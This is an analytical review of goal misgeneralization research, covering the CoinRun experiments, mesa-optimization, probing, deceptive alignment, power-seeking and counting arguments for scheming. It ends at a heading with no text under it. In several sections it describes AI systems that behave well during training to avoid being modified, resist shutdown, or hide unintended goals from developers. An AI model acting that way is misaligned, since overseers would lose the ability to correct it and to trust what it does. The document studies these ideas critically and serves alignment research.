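# Goal misgeneralization claims: what they assume about goal-directedness and interpretability

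## What is claimed when a model is said to have learned the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a way a machine-learning model can fail in situations its training did not cover. The model keeps the skills it learned but behaves as if it were using them for something other than what its developers trained it to do, even though the rewards in training went to the right behaviour. The failure interests AI safety researchers because a system that competently does the wrong thing can cause more harm than one that stops working. People disagree about what the word "goal" implies about the model, and much of that disagreement already arises in the standard example, a small video game.

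*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun as a test bed for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. A character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. Only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so trainers can use as many different ones as they like, and an agent gains little from memorizing any of them.

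Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This happened across training runs with different random seeds.

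The word "ignored" needs some care, because a character that crosses a level from left to right will bump into many coins on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a script that cycled at random through three rightward moves. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the original result and then made the coin invisible as a control. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it probably collected coins by accident.

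Collecting the coin is the intended objective here, the one the reward was meant to make the agent achieve. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy, a goal that agrees with the intended one in training but may differ from it later. Both earned exactly the same reward throughout training, so the feedback could not distinguish between them, and which one the agent learned depended on which was easier for that network and training algorithm to learn. Moving the coin was a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those afterwards, and it meant that reaching the end no longer guaranteed collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that survive a change, and some proxy must track reward in training but not in the new setting. They regard both as weak conditions that almost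 any realistic task would meet, though neither guarantees that the model will learn the proxy.

### Four claims in one

Anyone who says that the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal is making four claims at once:

1. The agent missed the intended objective.
2. Its capabilities survived the change of setting.
3. It was pursuing something.
4. What it was pursuing was some particular goal G (here, the right-hand end of the level) and not another.

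In a game, where the reward is a line of code, it is easy to establish that the agent missed the objective. This can be quite unclear for systems that learn from human judgement. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, because the people who rated the model's answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may well have preferred such advice. If they did, the feedback was at fault and the failure was specification gaming, in which a model does what a flawed reward favours. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the model scores on the reward that trained it: well if it is gaming its specification, badly if its goal has misgeneralized.

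A bad score can also mean that the agent is incompetent. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it, avoiding every obstacle as nimbly as before, and was penalised repeatedly. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization. Some of the missed coins in CoinRun arguably also reflect incompetence. *CoinRun* describes a trained agent that jumps up and down forever with the coin to its left, and Langosco and colleagues themselves count getting stuck as a failure of capability.

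An average test score can mix failures from lack of ability with failures from pursuing the wrong goal, so an experimenter has to separate them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this with a second score, not used in training, that measures success at the proxy goal. If an agent does badly at the intended task but well at the proxy, lack of ability is a poor explanation. The check works only if someone has already guessed the proxy and can define it. In one of the study's games, where a mouse gathers keys to open chests, a proxy was hard to define, so the experimenters counted the keys the mouse was carrying.

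Whether the agent was pursuing any goal is a separate question, because a habit can look just like a goal from outside. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe how psychologists distinguish the two. A rat learns to find water at a certain place in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little retraining, that is evidence that it represents a goal; if it keeps going, the behaviour looks habitual. By this standard the CoinRun agent's behaviour looks habitual, since it still runs to where the coin used to be. The comparison is slightly unfair because the agent, unlike the rat, does no learning during the test, although the coin is in plain view on its screen. The test is also evidence only against the coin being the goal. The agent may have the end of the level as its goal, or it may have a habit of running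 right, and finding out would require changing the end of the level.

The third claim on the list therefore rests on a premise about goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuing some goal explains a system's behaviour. Without that premise, we can still say that the agent fails by running right and missing coins, but not that it learned the wrong goal.

Identifying the specific goal requires still more evidence. Langosco and colleagues point out that the agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, since one stood beside the coin in every training level. Their follow-up test favoured "move right" over "move to the wall", which slightly weakens the claim that the agent learned a goal, because moving right indefinitely is the interpretation that least resembles pursuing an outcome. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk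 and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the general difficulty with a hypothetical agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in those mazes. Testing the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would distinguish these two goals, but would not distinguish "reach something red" from, say, "reach something that stands out from the wall". Each further test separates only the candidates that somebody has thought of. Claiming that the goal was G requires a way to check, either a well-chosen series of tests or an examination of the network's internals.

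### What each account requires

There are four influential accounts of what it takes for a model to have learned the wrong goal, and they differ mainly in how much they assume about the model's internals.

Hubinger and colleagues assume the most. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through settings of a network's weights, but the network it produces usually is not. Training could in principle produce a network that runs its own search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the one that ranks highest on an internal criterion. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whichever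 criterion happened to perform well in training, not one that a programmer wrote. It may agree with the training objective only on the training data, in which case the model's capabilities might generalize while its objective does not.

Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. A human designer optimized it to keep water in the bottle, but it runs no search. One can still find an objective that its behaviour maximizes, even if it is only the objective of behaving exactly like a bottle cap. They therefore distinguish the mesa-objective, which only an optimizer has and which its own computation uses, from the behavioural objective, which a system appears to optimize. Formally, the behavioural objective is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour, would recover.

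On this account, nobody knows whether the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal. It may compare routes and pick the one that ends furthest right, or its weights may amount to a set of reflexes such as "obstacle ahead, jump; otherwise, run right". Whether it is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, so footage of it playing cannot settle the question, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The account also assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though a footnote says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

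*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) relaxes the condition. It describes a policy (the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions) as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The clearest illustration is an agent called PlaNet, which has three learned parts. One estimates the present state of the environment, another predicts what state follows from an action, and a third predicts reward. At each step PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the expected reward and refines its plan accordingly. If PlaNet has a goal, it is in the reward model. An agent like this can become more skilled while its goal stays wrong, because if the reward model is biased, better predictions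 about the world make the agent more competent at reaching the wrong outcomes.

Most networks have no such labelled parts. Ngo and colleagues also count a goal as internally represented when a single network holds outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly, spread through its weights and activations. They considered a stricter definition, closer to the mesa-optimizer, but set it aside because they found it hard to specify precisely what would qualify. Their broader definition still makes a claim about the inside of the system, namely that something in the network represents an outcome and guides the choice of actions towards it.

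Their definition of goal misgeneralization is looser. It requires only that behaviour in the new setting competently advance a high-level goal other than the intended one. The CoinRun agent's behaviour meets this definition if running to the end of a level counts as a high-level goal. They bring in internally represented goals for their larger argument, which is about systems that would keep pursuing a goal in conditions quite unlike their training. Whether the CoinRun agent has such a goal is again an open question, but the requirement is weaker than before because the agent need not run an explicit search over routes. Unlike a set of well-tuned reflexes, it would have to represent the end of the level, or some other outcome, and choose its moves because it predicts that they lead there.

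With Langosco and colleagues the condition moves from the inside of the system to the explanation of its behaviour. In words, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward. Their formal version says that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over the trajectories $\tau$ that it produces in the test environment,

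$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

A trajectory is the record of a run. The term $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of that record if the system is an agent optimizing some reward function, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the system is a device, a fixed rule that optimizes nothing. The inequality compares how well these two hypotheses predict the behaviour, without reference to search or internal representations.

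CoinRun is the leading example in the paper by Langosco and colleagues, and it fits the verbal definition well. But they calculated the two probabilities in the formal definition only for a small grid world, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The claim that the CoinRun agent is an agent rather than a device therefore rests on the impression it makes, without a calculation to support it. The impression could be right. A character that only moved right would presumably die at the first serious obstacle, so a device that explains the agent's runs has to include a good deal about when to jump. The result of the comparison would depend on how probable one considers rules like "run right and jump at obstacles" before seeing any evidence, and Langosco and colleagues admit that useful prior probabilities over objectives are generally hard to define.

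Shah and colleagues, who wanted an account that applied beyond reinforcement learning, make the weakest assumptions. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if its developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They say explicitly that the model needs no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue one. The goal is an as-if goal, which an observer attributes to the model because it predicts the model's behaviour.

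Two of their examples show how broad this definition is. In one, an assistant learns from the past choices of a user called Alice and books flights for her. It picks the flight with the highest weighted sum of cost, number of stops and whether any leg is at night. Alice's true weights are $(-1, -5, -3)$, so she dislikes all three. The weights $(1, -5, 2)$ explain her past choices just as well, but an assistant that settles on them will seek out expensive night flights, though it will still avoid stops as she wishes. Changing the weights would fix this, so the assistant is capable of pursuing the intended goal. This system has an explicit objective that anyone can read. In the other example, a classifier for skin lesions tended to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues note that one can interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting rulers, but hardly anyone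 would say that the classifier is trying to find rulers in any further sense. Bottle caps don't qualify because, by their standards, a convincing example must involve a non-trivial task at which the model scores close to the best possible.

CoinRun has been classified as goal misgeneralization, with reaching the end of the level as the unintended goal. It is not obvious that the agent meets the capability condition, which the definition of Langosco and colleagues lacks. An agent that reaches the end of most levels can clearly run, jump and dodge. But collecting a coin wherever it lies may also mean turning back for one the character has passed, which training never required. The agent could probably learn to do this with a little tuning. A direct test would tune the finished agent rather than train a new one on levels with more varied coin positions.

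Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, which lets video very nearly settle a claim about the CoinRun agent's goal that it could not otherwise decide. But several goals may fit the same behaviour in that setting, so saying that the agent's goal in the test levels was to reach the end implies nothing about a third kind of level. Saying that the agent had a mesa-objective would imply something about those levels, because Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer, which computes its actions from its mesa-objective, to keep pursuing that objective after a distribution shift. Anyone who cites CoinRun as a warning about how a more capable system would behave in a new setting is relying on a stronger account than the one CoinRun clearly satisfies.

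The accounts also disagree about how goal misgeneralization relates to mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the learned model runs a search. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct, because a model can misgeneralize without any internal search, and a mesa-optimizer with the right objective can still cause concern because of the means it finds to achieve it.

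### Checking from the inside

Where an account puts its condition inside the system, behaviour is indirect evidence, and a direct check has to look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The usual first tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from those numbers. In its simplest form, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, sets it out, the probe predicts a property $y$ from the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ by

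$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where the researcher fits $W$ and $b$ to examples with known answers. If the probe is accurate, the information is there. Whether the network uses it is a separate question.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three internal units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the middle unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. Given 2, 5 and 1, the units hold 7, 8 and 1, and the network outputs 8. A probe on the first unit will recover $i+j$ correctly on every input, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

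An activation intervention tests for influence by changing an activation and observing what happens. Overwriting the 7 with a 100 leaves the answer at 8, but overwriting the 8 changes the answer. The same logic applies to real networks, although they are messier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments in which researchers removed a property such as part of speech from a language model's representations to see whether performance suffered. One conclusion was that probes do not always pick out features that the model uses. More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided the features that a probe relied on into those that also affected the model's output and those that mattered only to the probe. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than removing an equal number of the others. Removing the probe-only features disturbed the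 probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour.

Interventions are also limited, because a successful one shows that a piece of information matters without showing how the network handles it. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) observes that deleting information from an early layer will damage performance even if the network processes that information several layers later.

Goals are also hard to probe for because a probe needs examples with known answers. A researcher who wants a probe for the coin's position can label thousands of screens, because the coin is visible. The labels for a probe of the agent's goal would have to say what the goal is, which is what is in doubt. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly observes that probing suits belief-like states, and that it is not obvious how to extend it to goals without independent information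 about what the goals are. Finding the coin's position in the CoinRun agent's activations would not show that the agent seeks the coin, since an agent can represent an object that it does not seek. Much better evidence of its goal would be a state that tracks the end of the level and, when a researcher changes it to represent another place, sends the character there.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that testing a system's behaviour or its internals can give an objective answer about its goals. Behavioural tests depend on how finely one chooses to describe a goal: a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Internal tests assume that a goal corresponds to a distinct state, but two systems, or two parts of one system, may be directed at the same thing through quite different mechanisms.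 A system's goal may also depend partly on things outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

The objection is strongest against attempts to name one exact goal, since there may be no deeper answer to whether the goal is "the end of the level" or "as far right as possible". It seems weaker when the question is whether a network compares predicted outcomes before it acts, because that question is about an algorithm and has an answer even if the outcomes are hard to put into words. Rajcic and Søgaard also say that they can accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions up front.

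### Deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is a version of the claim that needs both premises in nearly their strongest form. In it, a model with an unintended goal behaves well in training because it expects that training would otherwise change it. Hubinger and colleagues explain the incentive with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training modifies the robot only in the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three. A robot that knows these rules can therefore reach B more often by going to A during training.

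A deceptively aligned model changes its behaviour once it judges that the danger of modification has passed. For this to happen, the model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights, have some grasp of what training is selecting for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Ngo and colleagues add a second motive for behaving well in training, because it makes people more likely to trust the model and to deploy copies of it. All this presupposes a system that plans over long periods and knows something about its own situation. The CoinRun agent shows no sign of this, since it does the same thing before and after the coin moves.

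A deceptive model is the hardest case to check. As Shah and colleagues point out, it behaves exactly like a model that does its task as intended throughout training, so developers cannot use records of that behaviour to tell them apart. Under their definition, the deceptive model would count as a failure only after it stopped pretending, because until then its behaviour is consistent with the intended goal. Detecting the problem earlier would require examining the inside of the network, and they recommend research on methods for doing so. They also warn that if developers use interpretability tools to decide which models to keep, they may keep one whose deception the tools also fail to detect.

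## How much goal-directedness the arguments for danger need

People who say that a model has learned the wrong goal usually predict that it will pursue that goal in untested situations, seek power or resist correction to achieve it, or hide it from its developers. These predictions are why papers about catastrophe discuss CoinRun, a video game with no real-world stakes. A model would have to be much more goal-directed to hide its goal than to pursue it in a new setting. An as-if goal that an observer has fitted to a single test setting isn't enough to support any of the three predictions.

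### Pursuing the goal in new situations

Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrates the first prediction with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and the board and uses the minimax algorithm, which searches the possible continuations for the move with the best worst-case outcome. The other looks up its moves in a table. Both play identically under the ordinary rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. The description "trying to win" fits both programs equally well before the change, but afterwards it predicts only the minimax program's behavior.

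The step from "its goal is G" to "it will pursue G elsewhere" is valid only if whatever produces the model's behaviour keeps producing actions that promote G when the situation changes, including new actions if the old ones stop working. This stability across contexts is the least goal-directedness the step needs, though the model's skills must also carry over, or it will fail at everything. The model doesn't have to care about distant outcomes, know that it is in training, or even represent G internally. A large enough set of reflexes would be enough if it happened to cover the new situations.

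The as-if goal "reach the end of the level" predicts the CoinRun agent's path in the test levels. But it would predict the path equally well if the agent's policy were to make the same moves in those levels and stand still in all others. An as-if goal can support a prediction about a new setting if observers have checked the goal against many varied settings. This is ordinary induction, and its strength depends on how much the new setting resembles the old ones.

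### Seeking power and resisting correction

The second prediction starts from instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes this roughly as the idea that some goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals. Standard examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping one's current goals. Ngo and colleagues repeat Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but add that survival helps a coffee-fetching machine only for as long as it takes to fetch the coffee.

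So a stable goal is not enough. The goal must concern outcomes far enough ahead that a shutdown would prevent them. The system must choose actions because it predicts their results, including actions it never took in training, and it must have some way of staying on that costs it less than it gains. Suppose that a system values a result at 1, that the result is ten steps away, and that avoiding shutdown costs the system 0.1 now. If it discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step, avoiding shutdown is worthwhile only if

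$$\gamma^{10} > 0.1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the left side is about 0.001, and the system lets people switch it off. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 0.9, and the system resists. The system has the same goal and knowledge in both cases and differs only in how much weight it gives later outcomes.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a version of the argument that makes no claim about what most goals have in common. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, shutting the agent down sooner necessarily leaves the goal less fully achieved. The argument also needs a premise about goal-directedness, which is that the agent counts this shortfall as a loss when it chooses what to do. Shutting down the CoinRun agent halfway through a level would also stop it from reaching the end, but the agent has no move that affects whether it is shut down, and nothing in its play suggests that it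 weighs such a loss.

The argument also has a formal version, in which Alex Turner and colleagues defined a state's power as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. They proved that the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards high-power states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that shutdown has little power in this sense because it leads only to itself and so rules out every other option. In the simplest case, an agent chooses once among three final states (a left room, a right room and shutdown), with rewards drawn independently from the same distribution. Shutdown is then the best choice only a third of the time.

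*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* criticises the later steps of the argument. Turner and colleagues conjecture, without arguing at length, that agents with enough concern for the future will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Even that would lead to human disempowerment only if the agents thought they had to disempower people to prevent shutdown. *The Veto Variable* reports an objection from the philosopher Gallow, who thinks the starting point is itself weaker than its advocates suggest, because randomly selected desires only bias an agent towards certain choices without guaranteeing them.

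A trained network's goal comes from training rather than from a random draw, so the theorem needs some connection to training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) provide one in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards in training, and assume that the trained agent learns a goal from this set. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent facing a choice about shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid shutdown. The result is relevant to goal misgeneralization because the set includes all the proxies that training failed to rule out. But the proof assumes goal-directedness, so it does not cover an agent whose good behaviour in training came from habits rather than a goal.

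*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection, that convergence arguments assume an agent with one overriding goal. Evolved agents have no single utility function, and the paper argues that truly intelligent AI would have to be similarly flexible, since an obsession with one goal would confine it to a narrow niche. This only partly answers the convergence arguments, because people have many competing goals and most still try to stay alive and earn money. Having several goals may limit how far an agent goes, because a goal like honesty can count against a grab for power. Ngo and colleagues allow for this, but they warn that a model searching hard for ways to make money will probably find some that it considers honest but we don't.

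### Hiding the goal

To hide its goal and act on it later, a model needs nearly everything it would need to seek power, plus some knowledge of its training. The robot on the three-by-three grid had both a long horizon and that knowledge, but Ngo and colleagues show that the two are separate requirements. A policy that cares only about immediate reward has no motive to hide its unintended goal, even if it knows everything about its training. It acts on that goal straight away, and training changes the policy.

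*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) connects this prediction to the previous one. An AI system that does not resist shutdown does not deceive anyone to avoid it, so it would not conceal its intentions while it waits to become strong enough. Developers who could establish that a system does not resist shutdown would not need separate evidence that it is not concealing its intentions in this way.

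They could not conclude that the system never deceives anyone. Language models learn from text that contains many lies, and Dung and Thormann (2026) classify a range of accounts that explain deceptive behaviour in these models as role-play. If a model is only playing a character, its lie is weak evidence that it has a goal of its own to protect. Ngo and colleagues also describe models that misbehave only where they expect supervisors not to notice. Such misbehaviour can increase reward during training, so it does not require a goal that extends beyond training. Concealing misconduct therefore requires less goal-directedness than concealing a goal.

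Fitting an as-if goal to a system's training behaviour doesn't help here, however much of that behaviour an observer has, because a perfect deceiver acts in training as if it had the intended goal.

### Useful systems without goals

Shah doubts that capable systems have to be goal-directed. He agrees that a superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous. But he suspects that some people equate superintelligence with pursuing a goal because they default to goals when explaining impressive behavior whose mechanism they don't understand. If so, this explanation mostly reflects their own ignorance and is a poor guide to what the system would do in extreme situations. The tic-tac-toe table is a small example of a useful system without a goal. Somebody chose its moves to serve a goal, but that goal is outside the system and need not be long-term.

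Any behaviour, even the bottle cap's, maximizes some utility function, so the claim that intelligent agents maximize expected utility doesn't show that they have goals. Shah wants "goal" to exclude such cases and to include things like human well-being, but he says he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory.

Shah used to say that an agent is not goal-directed if it takes whichever action its overseer would approve of most. Critics answered that pleasing the overseer is itself a goal, and that the agent searches over actions and scores them just as other optimizers do. Shah came to broadly agree, but maintained that pursuing one's own goals differs meaningfully from pursuing someone else's. I think this concession does little to weaken his argument here, because an agent that wants approval for its next action need not care about anything later.

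*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the dangers it describes require intelligence, means of acting on the world and goal-directedness together, so removing any one of them would help. It defines goal-directedness as a capacity to hold preferences about the world, which requires some persistent state to keep track of them. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model that only models the distribution of human text is not, though developers typically add goal-directedness when they tune it to follow instructions and please human raters. As a safer alternative, the paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without having goals.

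### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith examines "schemers", models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He assumes that the models he discusses are goal-directed in some sense, and describes two pictures of what that could mean. On the clean picture, a model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that holds its knowledge and its ability to reason about how to achieve a goal. Changing the goal in the slot redirects the whole engine. On the messy picture, the model's behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and there may be no clear line between its goals, beliefs and skills.

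Carlsmith relates messiness to being "sphex-ish", after the sphex wasp, a stock example of rigid instinct. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal, but it relies on brittle rules that stop promoting the goal when the inputs change a little. He treats this as a matter of degree and puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do new tasks, but they also grab a cookie because they happen to walk past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even though those instincts would misfire in a market such as crypto. Carlsmith expects AI systems around and somewhat above human level to be partly sphex-ish too.

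Carlsmith's main reason for thinking that messy systems can still be dangerous is that people are messy and some of them seek power. People can also do a job well for ulterior reasons, as spies do when they work in governments they despise. Messy goals are therefore compatible with scheming, but Carlsmith gives several reasons why they may make it less likely. If goals and skills are mixed together, training cannot turn an honest model into a schemer just by slightly adjusting a separate goal component, and may also have to change the model's habits and patterns of attention. A schemer might also do its tasks worse than a model that cares about them. Carlsmith gives the example of an animal-rights advocate who works on a factory farm to earn money for charity. However hard the advocate tried, his compassion would make him worse at the job than a man who loves the work.

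Scheming may also require cleaner goal-directedness than good behaviour does. A helpful assistant can get much of its reward from well-tuned habits. A schemer's helpful habits have to depend on its calculation that helping will bring it power, and it has to be ready to drop them when that calculation changes.

Carlsmith sympathises with a sceptic who says only that the model is a policy that gets high reward in training. This sceptic may allow that the model will do competent things elsewhere, but does not predict that those things will all serve the same goal. Carlsmith answers that arguments about instrumental convergence already depend on attributing goals in the stronger sense, so the sceptic's objection applies to much more than scheming. He does not claim that this attribution is correct, and he lists confusion about goal-directedness among his top candidates for how the whole discussion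 of alignment might have gone wrong.

### Counting possible goals

Even if a model has goals, an argument for danger still needs a reason to expect bad ones. Carlsmith offers a counting argument for schemers. A model that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. In that sense, more of the models that do well in training are schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to find a schemer.

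Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. By its logic, training should produce networks that memorize, because a network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that memorizes its training data can do anything on new inputs. Their example is adding two four-digit numbers, which has 100,000,000 possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that fit a training set of 992 problems, the share that gets even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on those problems do generalize. Researchers can find networks that fit the training data but fail on new inputs by rewarding failure on held-out data, but ordinary training avoids them.

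Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, choosing its midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle gives 1/4. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord, and the equivalent for an AI system is to specify how training works.

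One could still apply the principle of indifference to goals rather than functions if goals were the most fundamental part of explaining a system's behaviour. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental in this way "goal realism". They defend the opposite view, "goal reductionism", on which a model learns heuristics that different contexts activate, and talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. Their example is a hospital system that asks a language model for $N$ plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. The system has an explicit inner objective, but they argue that making $N$ enormous would yield plans that exploit quirks of the scorer, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than cunning plans to avoid lawsuits. The example counts against the first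 of the three predictions, because it shows that a system with an inner objective need not pursue it coherently.

Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a second argument. Anyone who rejects the principle of indifference has no reason to accept the counting argument, whatever they believe about goals.

Steven Byrnes replied in a comment on the essay that a sensible count gives more weight to simpler possibilities, which makes counting equivalent to favouring simplicity. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so a weighted count predicts that networks generalize, and the parody fails. The weighted count need not predict good goals, because "the goal is" followed by random content is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". Another commenter objected that the same reasoning would wrongly predict failure in CoinRun, where moving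 the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the agent's behaviour, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes argues that any goal is compatible with training if the model is capable of scheming for it, and that the CoinRun agent is nowhere near capable of that. He accepts that counting provides negligible evidence for doom if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

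I think Byrnes is right that the parody does not refute a weighted count. But the count he defends assumes a system that already has a goal, plans over the long term and understands its training. It concerns only which goal the system has, so it cannot be a reason to believe that training produces such systems. Turner, whose theorems helped formalize the study of power-seeking, goes further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and says that only flimsy arguments support deceptive alignment. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position. Its author concedes in the comments that counting is some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how developers train systems.

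Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This seems too confident, because there are arguments for scheming besides the counting argument. A model might pick up a long-range goal for reasons unrelated to deception, learn about its training later, and only then begin to protect the goal. Goal reductionism does not rule this out. Belrose and Pope concede that the view leaves open which learned patterns will dominate in situations far from the training data, and the first prediction is about that question.

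### What it takes to want something

Philosophers have several accounts of when a system has desires. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. The view allows very simple creatures to have desires. Dispositionalism is similar. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), it holds that a system has desires if its dispositions as a whole are those of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Dispositions include what the system would do in circumstances it has not met, so a single test setting is not enough to establish desires on this view either. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, representationalism requires an internal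 state that carries information, has content, can cause behaviour and plays a certain role in the system.

*AI Wellbeing* applies these accounts to language agents, which are language models with extra software that gives them a memory and lets them act. One such agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, there is little to unify the long series of conversations the agent went on to have, or to explain how the party came about. The goal was also written in the agent's description, so a representationalist has a candidate for the inner state. However, the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* present Butlin's view that a desire must play a richer role than representing a goal. Even if the agent did want to hold a party, it does not follow that it would resist someone who deleted the goal from its description, or lie to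 prevent the deletion.

Researchers agree less about language models without the extra software. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that sophisticated ones like ChatGPT are full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein investigate two conditions, internal representations and dispositions to act, and the paper's 2024 preprint treats robust dispositions as necessary for having desires. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that a system that predicts the next word must have intransitive preferences when prompted to choose between actions. It might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back with the option it started with.

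If Goldstein is right, such a model cannot be the perfect maximizer described in some convergence arguments. It could still be consistent enough to carry out a harmful plan, as people with inconsistent preferences are. But showing that a model has desires does not show that it is dangerous, because a system could satisfy any of these accounts of desire and have no desires about anything after the current conversation.

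### Training on long tasks

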